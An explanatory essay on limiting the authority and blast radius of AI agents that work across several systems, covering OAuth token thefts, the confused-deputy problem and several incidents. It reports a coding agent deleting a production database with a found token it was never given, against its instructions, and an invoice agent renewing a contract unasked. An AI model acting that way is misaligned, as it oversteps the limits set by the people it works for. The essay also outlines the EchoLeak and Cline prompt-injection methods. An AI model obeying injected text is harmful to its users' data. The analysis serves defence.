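# Authority boundaries and blast radius for AI agents that act across many systems

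## What an agent's credentials let it do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might read a message, look up a file and fill in a form, deciding after each step what to do next. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) describes this as running models and tools in a loop. Much of the work people want from agents involves several systems, and each requires credentials, which prove that the agent may act there. If an agent has credentials for email, file storage and payments, a mistake or a stranger's instructions in one system can affect what it does in the others.

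Engineers use "authority boundaries" to mean the limits on what an agent can bring about, and "blast radius" to mean the extent of the harm that can follow if the agent or its credentials fail. Almost everyone agrees that such an agent should have limits, but there is disagreement about where they belong. That debate draws on ideas about access control that predate the agents by about fifty years.

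### An assistant that pays invoices

For example, a small company's assistant might hold three tokens, for a mailbox, a cloud drive and a payment service, and a clerk has asked it to pay approved invoices. Normally, it opens a supplier's email, reads the attached invoice, finds the purchase order and the approval on the drive, checks that the amounts agree, and sends the money through the payment service.

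The company and the clerk are both principals. An action's principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority it happens. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the principal the unit of accountability, because an investigator asking who was responsible for an action traces it back to its principal. An AI agent can be a principal too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's, so that the logs show whether the agent or the employee acted.

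A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that a caller may act, such as a password or a key. A token is a credential that a service issues to a program so that the program can work without the user's password. Most web services issue tokens through a protocol called OAuth. Each token carries scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation it allows, such as "read mail" or "make payments". The scopes an agent holds make up its grant. Scopes tend to be coarse. One that allows payments typically covers every payment the account could fund, not just the invoice the clerk approved.

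When the assistant calls the payment service, the service first authenticates it, which means establishing who or what is calling. The service then performs authorization, which means determining what that caller may do. It can verify that the token is genuine and that its scope includes payments, but not whether the clerk wanted this payment.

OpenAI illustrates the gap with a similar invoice agent. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up invoice processing, so it tries to renew. The vendor may be on the permitted list and the amount within the limit, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the task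 and go ahead, and every component involved would let the payment through.

That was an honest mistake, but outsiders can exploit the same gap through prompt injection, in which they place text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The assistant has to read mail from strangers because invoices arrive that way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), and partner agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Security researchers would call such an agent a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that one party induces to misuse authority it holds from another.

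### Least privilege, and the question of least what

The standard advice is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as having every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that having fewer privileged programs leaves fewer to audit after a misuse. Least privilege was one of eight design principles they proposed because, they said, no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and they meant the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. The same reasoning applies well to agents, since a company that can't be sure its assistant will ignore a malicious email can still decide which privileges the assistant has when the email arrives.

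*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority, both of which "privilege" can mean. A permission is an operation that the system lets a program perform directly on an object. Authority is everything the program can bring about, whether directly or through other programs that respond to it. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read the password file and Bob does not. But Alice has permission to talk to Bob and is willing to send him copies of the text, so Bob has authority to read the file. An administrator who looked only at Bob's permissions would miss this. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege meant least permission or least authority, and called the difference enormous.

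The invoice assistant's authority can extend beyond its permissions. Suppose its drive token lets it edit spreadsheets, and the payroll program reads one of them every month to determine where to send salaries. The assistant then has authority over where salaries go, even though it has no permission on payroll. Or suppose it can send mail from the company's address, and a colleague in accounts acts on such mail without checking. Its authority then includes whatever the colleague will do on request. Blast radius includes harm from everything that happens downstream of the first call, so an estimate based on the list of scopes will usually be too small.

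An estimate of an agent's authority based only on its permissions can be too large. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to put an upper bound on authority. The first uses only the arrangement of permissions. It traces every path along which one program could influence another and assumes that each program will do the worst it can. This bound is safe but often very loose. The second also considers how some of the programs on those paths actually behave, which gives a tighter bound. For example, if the payment service refuses any payee who isn't on a list, the assistant has less authority over the company's money than its "make payments" scope suggests. Much of what security engineers build works this way, as an intermediary program whose refusals they can rely on. Whether anyone can rely on the language model's own refusals is more contentious.

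How much authority a job needs also depends on how the system hands over the objects involved. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can both copy a file. "cp" receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs to be able to open any file the user might name. When "cat" is run with its input and output redirected, the shell opens both files and passes them over already open, so "cat" needs no other access. (On real systems "cat" still runs with all of the user's authority, which was part of their complaint.) Like "cp", an invoice assistant with a mailbox-wide token can open everything in the mailbox, even when the clerk wants it to handle only one invoice.

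These definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, 2016) later proposed formal ones for a small programming language. The informal definitions are enough to see the problem with the payroll spreadsheet. But to find that problem, someone has to know both what the assistant can edit and what payroll reads, and in most companies different people know these two things.

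### Three domains and no common administrator

A security domain is a set of resources under one policy and one administrator. The mailbox, the drive and the payment service are three such domains, or two if a single administrator runs both mail and storage. Saltzer and Schroeder used "domain" differently, for the set of objects a principal can directly access at a given moment. In their sense, the assistant has one domain, which includes objects in the mailbox, the drive and the payment service.

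Suppose a forged invoice arrives by email with text that steers the assistant into paying it. The mail administrator's log records an authorised program opening a message, the drive's log records the same program opening a file, and the payment service's log records a valid token and an ordinary amount. Each log looks normal. Only someone comparing all three could see that the message led to the payment, and by default nobody has access to all of them.

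In its guide, OpenAI asks companies to build the missing record linking the person who started the task to the agent, the action and its effect. It also concedes that when an outside provider runs the agent platform, the company using it may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure. Security teams never learn about some agents. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), writing as Anthropic's deputy security chief, tells other security chiefs to assume that an employee has already connected an agent without telling them, and warns that refusing requests to connect agents leads to adoption with no monitoring.

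### Where "blast radius" comes from

Cloud engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives to describe how far the effects of an outage spread, and they were limiting that spread early on. In March 2008, Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced Availability Zones, which are groups of data centres that share no power supply or core network with each other, so a fault in one group should leave the others running. According to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, the company then considered joining its American and Irish regions into one seamless network but decided against it because errors could have spread from one region to the other.

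Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020) describe in *Millions of Tiny Databases* how a botched network change on 21 April 2011 made 13% of the virtual disks in a single zone unavailable. The disks all tried to recover through one shared control system, overloading it and disrupting requests across the whole region. The outage inspired Physalia, a database that AWS split into many small independent cells, each serving only a few clients. Brooker and colleagues use the term "blast radius reduction" for the general approach of trying to reduce the number of customers each outage affects, as well as making outages rare and short.

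AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. If ten cells share the work equally and one fails, 90% of requests go through as normal. Begg and Kang (2025), in *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, define blast radius as the "maximum impact" that a system failure or a faulty change might cause. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* (2019), a manifesto for testing live systems by injecting faults, also uses the phrase, in a rule that experimenters must contain the fallout for customers.

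Cloud security teams also use "blast radius" for the damage from a breach of one component, and the term extends easily to agents. Brooker, who co-wrote the Physalia paper and now works on agent safety at AWS, has applied it to both. But the analogy is weaker than the shared term suggests. AWS keeps its blast radius small by separating cells, and its engineers learn early never to touch more than one zone at a time. The invoice assistant is useful because it touches three systems at once, which makes it rather like the overloaded control system of 2011. An agent's failures also needn't be random. A bad software update affects whichever cell it reaches, whereas someone who has taken control of an agent can look for the most damaging thing it is able to do. So no figure like "one cell in ten" is available for an agent, and a definition has to start from what the agent can reach.

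### OpenAI's three quantities

OpenAI defines three terms. An agent's reachable surface is all the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and the places it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that could still happen despite the company's security controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause "before another independent decision is required".

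The guide's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send that way, but the agent has already read the records by the time the approver sees a draft, and the data can still leave by any other route the agent's permissions allow. For example, if the agent can also fetch web pages, a request to an outside address can carry data with it. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data the agent can read and the effects it can have outside.

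The three can change separately. Suppose a manager must approve any payment above $1,000 that the invoice assistant makes. The reachable surface stays the same, since the assistant can still open every message and file and call the payment service. The largest single payment it can complete alone drops to $1,000, though it could make that payment many times if nothing keeps a running total. Its effective blast radius shrinks for payments but hardly at all for the contents of the mailbox.

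OpenAI presents the three as a quick way to compare deployments, and they work for that. The guide gives no unit or formula for any of them, so quantifying blast radius is a separate problem. Much also depends on what counts as "independent". OpenAI classes a second model's review of the first one's plan as advisory, though it might look like another decision, and says such reviews should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

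### Four places to put a limit

A company can shrink the invoice assistant's blast radius in four ways. It can limit the objects the assistant is able to refer to, giving it only this invoice and the means to pay this supplier this amount, much as "cat" receives two open files. It can limit the token, with narrower scopes, a shorter life, and less authority each time one program passes a task to another. It can limit the combination of powers, so that an agent that reads strangers' mail and private files can't also send data out, even if each power would be acceptable alone. Or it can limit the effects, using a spending cap or a required approval to stop the outcomes that matter, whatever the assistant tries.

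OpenAI's guide recommends something of each, and a company can use all four, but they catch different failures. An assistant that held only references to approved invoices couldn't have renewed the lapsing subscription. A payments token would have allowed the renewal, unless the payment service offered tokens limited to a single bill. Rules about combining powers probably wouldn't have applied, because no secret was leaving the company. A spending cap would also have allowed the renewal, since the amount was within the limit. An approval step would have caught it only if someone had thought to require approval for new contracts.

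## Incidents in which access to one system led to harm in another

In the public cases with the most victims, attackers stole tokens held by an agent or another connected application and used them directly, without any agent misbehaving. In other cases, a stranger manipulated an agent through prompt injection, and in a few, an agent did damage during ordinary work without being attacked. The cause matters when a company decides where to put its limits, because an agent that refuses every suspicious request can't stop a thief from using its token without going through the agent.

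### The Drift thefts

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owns an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, deals and support requests. When someone at a company approved the connection, Drift received OAuth tokens for that company's Salesforce account. These included refresh tokens, which let the holder get new access tokens without asking the customer again. Drift stored the tokens for all its customers, so anyone who got into the store could enter every connected account.

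Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, found that from March to June 2025 an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company keeps source code. The attacker copied material from the code repositories and added a guest user, then got into Drift's environment on AWS and took the tokens (The Hacker News, 2025). According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported records in bulk and then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The researchers, who work for Google, think those credentials were the main target. If so, the theft from Salesforce was an intermediate step, since a password pasted into a support request could give the attacker access to a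 system that had no connection to Drift.

Salesloft had indicated that the thefts affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce. Two days after publishing its first account, Google reported that on 9 August the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as compromised. The email tokens gave access only to mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. The Salesforce tokens gave much broader access, and the attacker used them to query client accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases.

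On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the application from its marketplace. This ended the attackers' access about twelve days after it began. The data had already been stolen, so customers had to search their records for any credentials and change them.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number of companies that lost data is probably between these two figures, but neither was meant to measure it. CyberScoop noted that, as of Salesloft's September update, the company hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account, where the attack started.

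The customers' Salesforce accounts were separate from each other, much like AWS's cells, but Drift undid that separation by storing access tokens for all of them. The blast radius therefore extends both across one company's systems and across all the companies that use the same vendor. A customer can reduce the harm in its own systems by granting Drift less access, but it can't control how many other customers' tokens are in the same store.

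### Gainsight and Klue

Attackers used the same method against customers of Gainsight in November 2025 and of Klue in June 2026. The tokens were the kind that AI agents hold, though neither case depended on an agent.

Gainsight sells a platform for tracking a company's dealings with its customers. Its applications had tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts, which attackers used to run bulk queries and copy records. On 19 November Salesforce announced that it had noticed unusual activity and revoked the applications' access. Dissent (2025) reproduces the notice in *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign involving an application connected*, and in it Salesforce points out that customers install and manage these applications themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 200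 potentially affected Salesforce instances. Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* (2025) reports that Salesforce first identified three affected customers and then lengthened the list, while Gainsight's chief executive maintained that only a handful had data affected. Google's figure and the chief executive's could both be right, because an attacker can hold a working token for an account and take little or nothing from it.

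In June 2026 an attacker breached Klue, whose Battlecards product uses customers' sales records to help them compete. Klue had given an outside company a credential for a limited pilot in 2022, and nobody revoked it when the project ended. NHIMG (2026), a training company that compiled a timeline of the breach, identifies this credential as the GitHub access token that the attacker used. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), the attacker used the token on 11 June to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' other systems, and the code collected the customers' OAuth tokens. The security firm CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token.

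Besides Salesforce, customers had connected Klue to services including HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Google Drive and Slack. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a notice from the body that oversees US brokers, lists these connections. The bulk exports that victims described came mainly from Salesforce. NHIMG cites the security firm ReliaQuest, which saw almost 1,000 queries in 15 minutes at one customer and an export that ran for over six hours at another. Another firm, Obsidian Security, analysed thefts of up to about 13.9 million records. Huntress, a security company among the victims, lost business contacts, pricing and sales notes, but said the attacker got no passwords or payment card details from its account.

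Klue cut off the access on 12 June, the morning Salesforce warned it of suspicious activity, and Salesforce disabled the integration for everyone on 17 June. By then an extortion group called Icarus had the data, and NHIMG records that the group published some of it on 22 June. Klue later told customers that Icarus was deleting what it had taken, but The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* describes a second group that claimed to have obtained the data from Icarus and made its own demands. Revoking a token stops further copying, but the victim then has only the thieves' word that they have deleted the data they already copied.

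There is no official count of Klue's victims. Roughly two dozen customers had confirmed that the attack reached their Salesforce accounts when SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* appeared in June. The figure of 195, which also circulated, comes from the second extortion group, and extortionists have an obvious reason to make a breach look large. Salesforce, in a statement that Martin, in *Another OAuth Hack*, quotes, mentioned possible access to "a subset of customer data". NHIMG also looked for the source of a claim of 700 or more victims and found none. (It may be Drift's number attached to the wrong breach.)

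Accounts differ on who noticed the attack. Klue credits Salesforce, The Next Web credits ReliaQuest with an independent discovery, and FINRA attributes the detection to Klue. These accounts could all be true. More importantly, someone noticed within a day, whereas the Drift attacker had at least ten days. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), which reviews all three cases, warns that the activity often looked the same as normal integration traffic. In Klue's case, however, NHIMG reports that the attacker's software identified itself differently from the real application and called an older version of Salesforce's API. A more careful attacker could have copied both details, so the quick detection is weak evidence that monitoring will catch the next attack.

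Some attackers in the same series of campaigns got access by tricking employees instead of breaking into a vendor. According to Microsoft, callers posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve an application disguised as Salesforce's own data-loading tool. That approval gave the attackers a valid token.

Salesforce, Google and Microsoft all stress that Salesforce itself had no vulnerability. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) says the same of Gong, a sales service that customers could connect to Klue, and adds that the affected customers had chosen to connect the two. As far as anyone has shown, this is correct. Each service checked the token and did what it allowed, so these cases concern authority boundaries as well as vendor security. With no bug in Salesforce to patch, customers could only have protected themselves beforehand by connecting fewer applications, granting them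 less access, or monitoring them more closely.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

The breach that Vercel disclosed in April 2026 crossed more systems than the Salesforce thefts, and the token at its centre existed so that an AI agent could work across applications. Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In June 2025, Context.ai had released a product whose AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in users' other accounts with their permission. Vercel itself was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

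An attacker broke into Context.ai's AWS environment and stole OAuth tokens belonging to its users. The attacker used one token to take over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there got into Vercel's internal systems. In its public bulletin on the incident, Vercel (2026) doesn't explain how access through an outside application became control of the whole Google account, although this step expanded the attacker's authority the most.

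The chain ended at customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. They often include database passwords and keys for other services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which stops anyone from reading its value afterwards. The attacker listed and decrypted variables without that mark. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive", which is a little misleading because the term describes the setting, not the contents. It told customers to treat any keys and passwords in them as exposed and to replace them. It also warned that deleting a project or account wouldn't help, because the stolen credentials could still open the systems they belonged to.

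Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March and thought it had dealt with it. It hired CrowdStrike, informed one customer it knew to be affected, and shut down the environment. About a month later, in April, it learned, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the agent product did not revoke those tokens, which were still valid at Google. To contain a breach of an agent, a company has to know which other services accept the agent's credentials.

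Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. In its bulletin, Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai's application, which may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. The incident depended on both the broad access and the compromise, so preventing either would have protected Vercel's customers. Whether an employee should be able to grant that access is a question about who sets an agent's limits.

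Vercel hasn't said how many customers were affected. It first described them as a limited subset, then found a small number of additional accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that it considers unrelated to the incident. After checks with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it said the attacker hadn't tampered with the software packages it publishes, which other companies build into their own products. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after disclosure. Vercel has confirmed that the attacker read the variables, but its bulletin doesn't establish whether anyone used the exposed passwords against customers' own systems, so any further harm remains unknown.

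### EchoLeak and Cline

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security published EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and messages that the employee is allowed to see. The employer grants this access by switching the product on, so an attack through Copilot doesn't require a stolen token. The researchers showed that an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved that email, Copilot could place private information in a web address that the employee's browser would load automatically. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

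The researchers demonstrated a flaw, and nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft accepted the finding, rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check that claim because it rests on Microsoft's records. The demonstration showed, as the token thefts could not, that an outsider can cause harm without holding any credential, using only access that Copilot was supposed to have. The attack worked because the same model could read a stranger's email, read an employee's files and send data outside. Narrowing Copilot's access to files would have reduced what could leak, but an assistant that searches an employee's files has to be able to read them.

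Cline, which makes a coding agent, used a second AI agent to sort bug reports that anyone could file on its public GitHub page. In February 2026, Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed that text in a report could make the sorting agent run commands, and that an attacker could go from there to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline disabled the agent after he published his findings, but one publishing credential still worked. About a week later, someone used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed a separate agent program, OpenClaw, on users' computers.

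Cline confirmed the unauthorised release, withdrew it after about eight hours and revoked the credential. Khan believes that somebody found his test of the attack and copied it. The practical harm seems to have been slight, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, though it was installed on every computer without the owner's consent. The route is more worrying than the outcome, because the attacker could have used it to ship something much worse to the same computers. Cline had given the sorting agent no permission to publish anything, but the agent had authority to do so in Miller and Shapiro's sense, because what it could write in one part of the build system affected another part that held the credential.

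### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their businesses, had a coding agent working on a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using a token it had found in an unrelated place. The volume held the production data. No attacker was involved. The deletion took nine seconds, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which relates the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X.

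PocketOS had created the token for a different purpose, and no one had given it to the agent. A list of the agent's intended permissions would have shown only staging. The agent could reach more than that because it could read files on a developer's machine, and one of them contained a credential for everything the company had at Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side of the story. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events and differ mostly on what made it possible.

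| | Crane's account, from heise online | Railway's account, from Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The token | PocketOS made it to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete volumes | It carried account-wide access, the broadest of Railway's levels; a suitable narrower scope existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| The deletion | Railway asked for no confirmation and gave no warning | The interface ran any authenticated request at once, as automated programs expect; the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay |
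| The backups | They went with the volume, leaving a copy three months old | The deletion made them look unavailable to the customer; Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
| The wider cause | AI companies are putting agents into production faster than they build safety measures | Agents act on an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift |

Railway concedes a good deal, but its claim that the right scope existed is harder to accept, at least going by Abdelwahab's own description of the tokens. Railway's ordinary tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or one environment within a project. These levels limit where a token works, but he doesn't say that they limit which operations it allows. Finer permissions come only with OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications. A token restricted to staging would have saved the database. But PocketOS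 wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service, and a token for the production environment might well have allowed deletion of the production volume too.

Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied, in what news reports called a confession, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This is weak evidence about why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the computation that led to the error. The agent also acknowledged breaking a rule in Cursor's instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. But heise online describes that rule as covering commands in Git, a program for managing versions of code, and the agent had sent its request to a cloud host. Whether such instructions should count as a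 boundary at all is a separate dispute, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are also relevant to it.

Railway recovered PocketOS's database after first indicating that it couldn't. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. The heise online report predates the announcement and describes the company as working from its three-month-old copy, so people who read only the early coverage may still think the loss was permanent. Before the recovery, PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings from emails, calendars and payment records, and some rental firms couldn't work without the software.

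Railway's *Changelog #0288* then announced that volumes deleted through its programming interface would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Railway had assumed that only people, not programs, would delete volumes by mistake. With the change in place, the same agent with the same excessive token could still take a production service down for a while, but PocketOS could have undone the deletion on its own. The change wouldn't help with thefts like those involving Drift or Klue, because no one can undo the copying of data.

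### Gaps in the record

These cases became public for different reasons, which have little to do with how typical they are. Crane posted about the PocketOS deletion on X because he was angry. It would probably have stayed private if PocketOS had recovered its data within the hour, or if Crane had been less willing to embarrass his own company. Aim Security and Khan look for flaws and publish what they find. The Salesforce thefts came out because Salesforce could see them across its customers, and because extortionists name victims who don't pay.

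Companies also choose how visible to make their disclosures. Privacy Guides' *Data Breach Roundup (June 19-25)* (2026) points out that Klue's announcement carried a tag instructing search engines not to list it. Many of the Klue customers that disclosed they were affected, such as Huntress, Tanium, Recorded Future and Snyk, are security companies. The attacker may have preferred them, or Klue may have sold mainly to them. It seems at least as likely that security companies check their logs more carefully and feel more pressure to admit what they find, in which case other victims are missing from the list. Some victims may not know they were affected, especially where an employee connected the application without telling anyone.

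Published accounts of these incidents get revised, sometimes a lot. Google widened its account of the Drift incident within two days. Microsoft withdrew two of the internet addresses it had published as signs of the attackers, because they belonged to a researcher. Trend Micro (2026), a security vendor, first estimated that the Vercel intrusion began around June 2024. It later moved the start to around February 2026, which cut its estimate of how long the attacker had been inside by some twenty months, and traced the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai. A table of incidents built from first reports will have many of the details wrong.

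The larger problem is that nobody publishes a count of uneventful use, though companies run agents with broad tokens every day without incident. Without that count, the cases can't give a rate of harm per agent, token or task. They also can't settle whether agents are more dangerous than the ordinary integrations firms have used for years, or whether agents with narrow permissions cause fewer incidents than agents with wide ones. A longer list of cases wouldn't fix this, because it might only mean that more people use agents or that more reporters write about them.

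Limits that work rarely appear in public reports. Google's report mentions the mailboxes that the Drift attacker couldn't reach only because the attacker reached others. If a thief steals a token that can read one folder for ten minutes, or a host blocks an agent from deleting a database, there is usually no victim to notify and little for the press to cover. The public record therefore over-represents companies whose limits failed, and it can't be used to estimate how often any particular kind of limit succeeds.

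## The confused deputy and the case for tying authority to each object

The case for each kind of limit therefore rests mostly on argument and occasionally on proof. The oldest argument is for putting the limit at the object, so that naming a file, an account or a payee is inseparable from having the right to use it. This argument grew out of an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run.

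### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from around 1977 about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

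Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a flaw in each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL in particular, but BILL wasn't the only sensitive file, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever another one appeared. In Hardy's view,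 the code for debugging output was correct until the engineers added the license. To foresee the problem, they would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. A company that connects one more account to a working agent faces much the same problem.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its license, and it couldn't tell the operating system which it meant to use. Tymshare first let programs "switch hats", so the compiler could ask to open a file on the user's authority alone. A request for BILL would then have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed to switch between more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

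He came to prefer capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The engineers would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would give it a capability for the debugging file instead of typing the file's name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

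Hardy had a stake in capabilities as senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was built around them. He gives no figures for his claim that capability systems usually turned out smaller than the alternatives. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. That warning matters for agents because capabilities would have to be added to existing mail and payment services, which nobody is going to rebuild from scratch.

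### A definition in four conditions

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a definition. Write (o, r) for the privilege of performing operation o on resource r, and Priv(p) for all the privileges a principal p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there is a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user does not hold the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy does hold it.
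3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

In Hardy's case, o is "write" and r is BILL. Nothing in the definition depends on compilers or files.

Taken literally, however, the conditions also cover things nobody would call an attack. Whenever the compiler records statistics, it writes to STAT in response to a request from a user who can't write there. Gallo therefore refines the definition by asking whether the request picked out the target and whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. Users never mention STAT, so writing there is the compiler's own record-keeping. A shopper who pays through a payment gateway can't move money between banks directly but is entitled to cause the transfer, so that is ordinary delegation. The request that named BILL is an attack because the user chose the target and had no right to have anything written there.

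### Forged web requests and borrowed cloud roles

Browsers can be confused deputies too. When someone logs in to a bank's site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests as proof of the login. If the person then opens a malicious page, that page can make the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser may attach the cookie to that request, even though the page's author has never seen it. Engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery.

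*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard for cookies, attributes a weakness in cookies to ambient authority, which a program has because of who it is and uses merely by naming a target. The web address says what to act on and the cookie supplies the right to do it, so an attacker can choose the address while the victim's browser supplies the cookie. Barth suggests that sites consider putting the secret in the address instead, which would make each address a capability, but adds that this is "not a panacea".

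The classic remedy is a large random value that the site puts in its own forms and checks when a form is submitted. A malicious page normally can't read the value, so it can't forge a valid form. However, developers have to add the value to every form, as Valsorda (2025) notes in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*. Some browser makers tried withholding cookies by default from risky requests from other sites, but this broke so many login systems that the change mostly failed. Valsorda recommends using a header that browsers send to show whether a request began on the same site, on another site or directly with the user (MDN, *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*). All major browsers have sent it since 2023, and version 1.25 of the Go programming language includes a check based on it.

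AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a similar fault between companies. In its example, a vendor called Example Corp monitors customers' cloud spending. Each customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that another account can take on. The customer then allows Example Corp to use the role and tells it the role's name. Because these names aren't secret, another customer can give the first customer's role name as its own and have Example Corp act on the first customer's account.

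The remedy is an external ID. Example Corp generates a different ID for each customer and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. The customer sets its role to reject any request without the right ID. AWS says the vendor must control the IDs, since a malicious customer who could choose one would enter the victim's. The IDs prevent mix-ups between customers, but they don't stop an intruder inside Example Corp's systems, like the one in Drift's, who could attach the correct ID to each request.

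AWS's own services can also be deputies. Suppose a company lets CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, save logs in the company's storage. If the permission has no other conditions, a stranger who knows the storage area's name can set up CloudTrail in another account to save logs there, because the permission applies to the service regardless of who configured it. The company can prevent this by adding a condition that names the account CloudTrail must be acting for.

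The remedies that the web and AWS adopted leave the deputy with its broad authority and give the system receiving the request one more fact about who is behind it. Capability researchers prefer to design systems that don't need that fact.

### Access-control lists and capabilities

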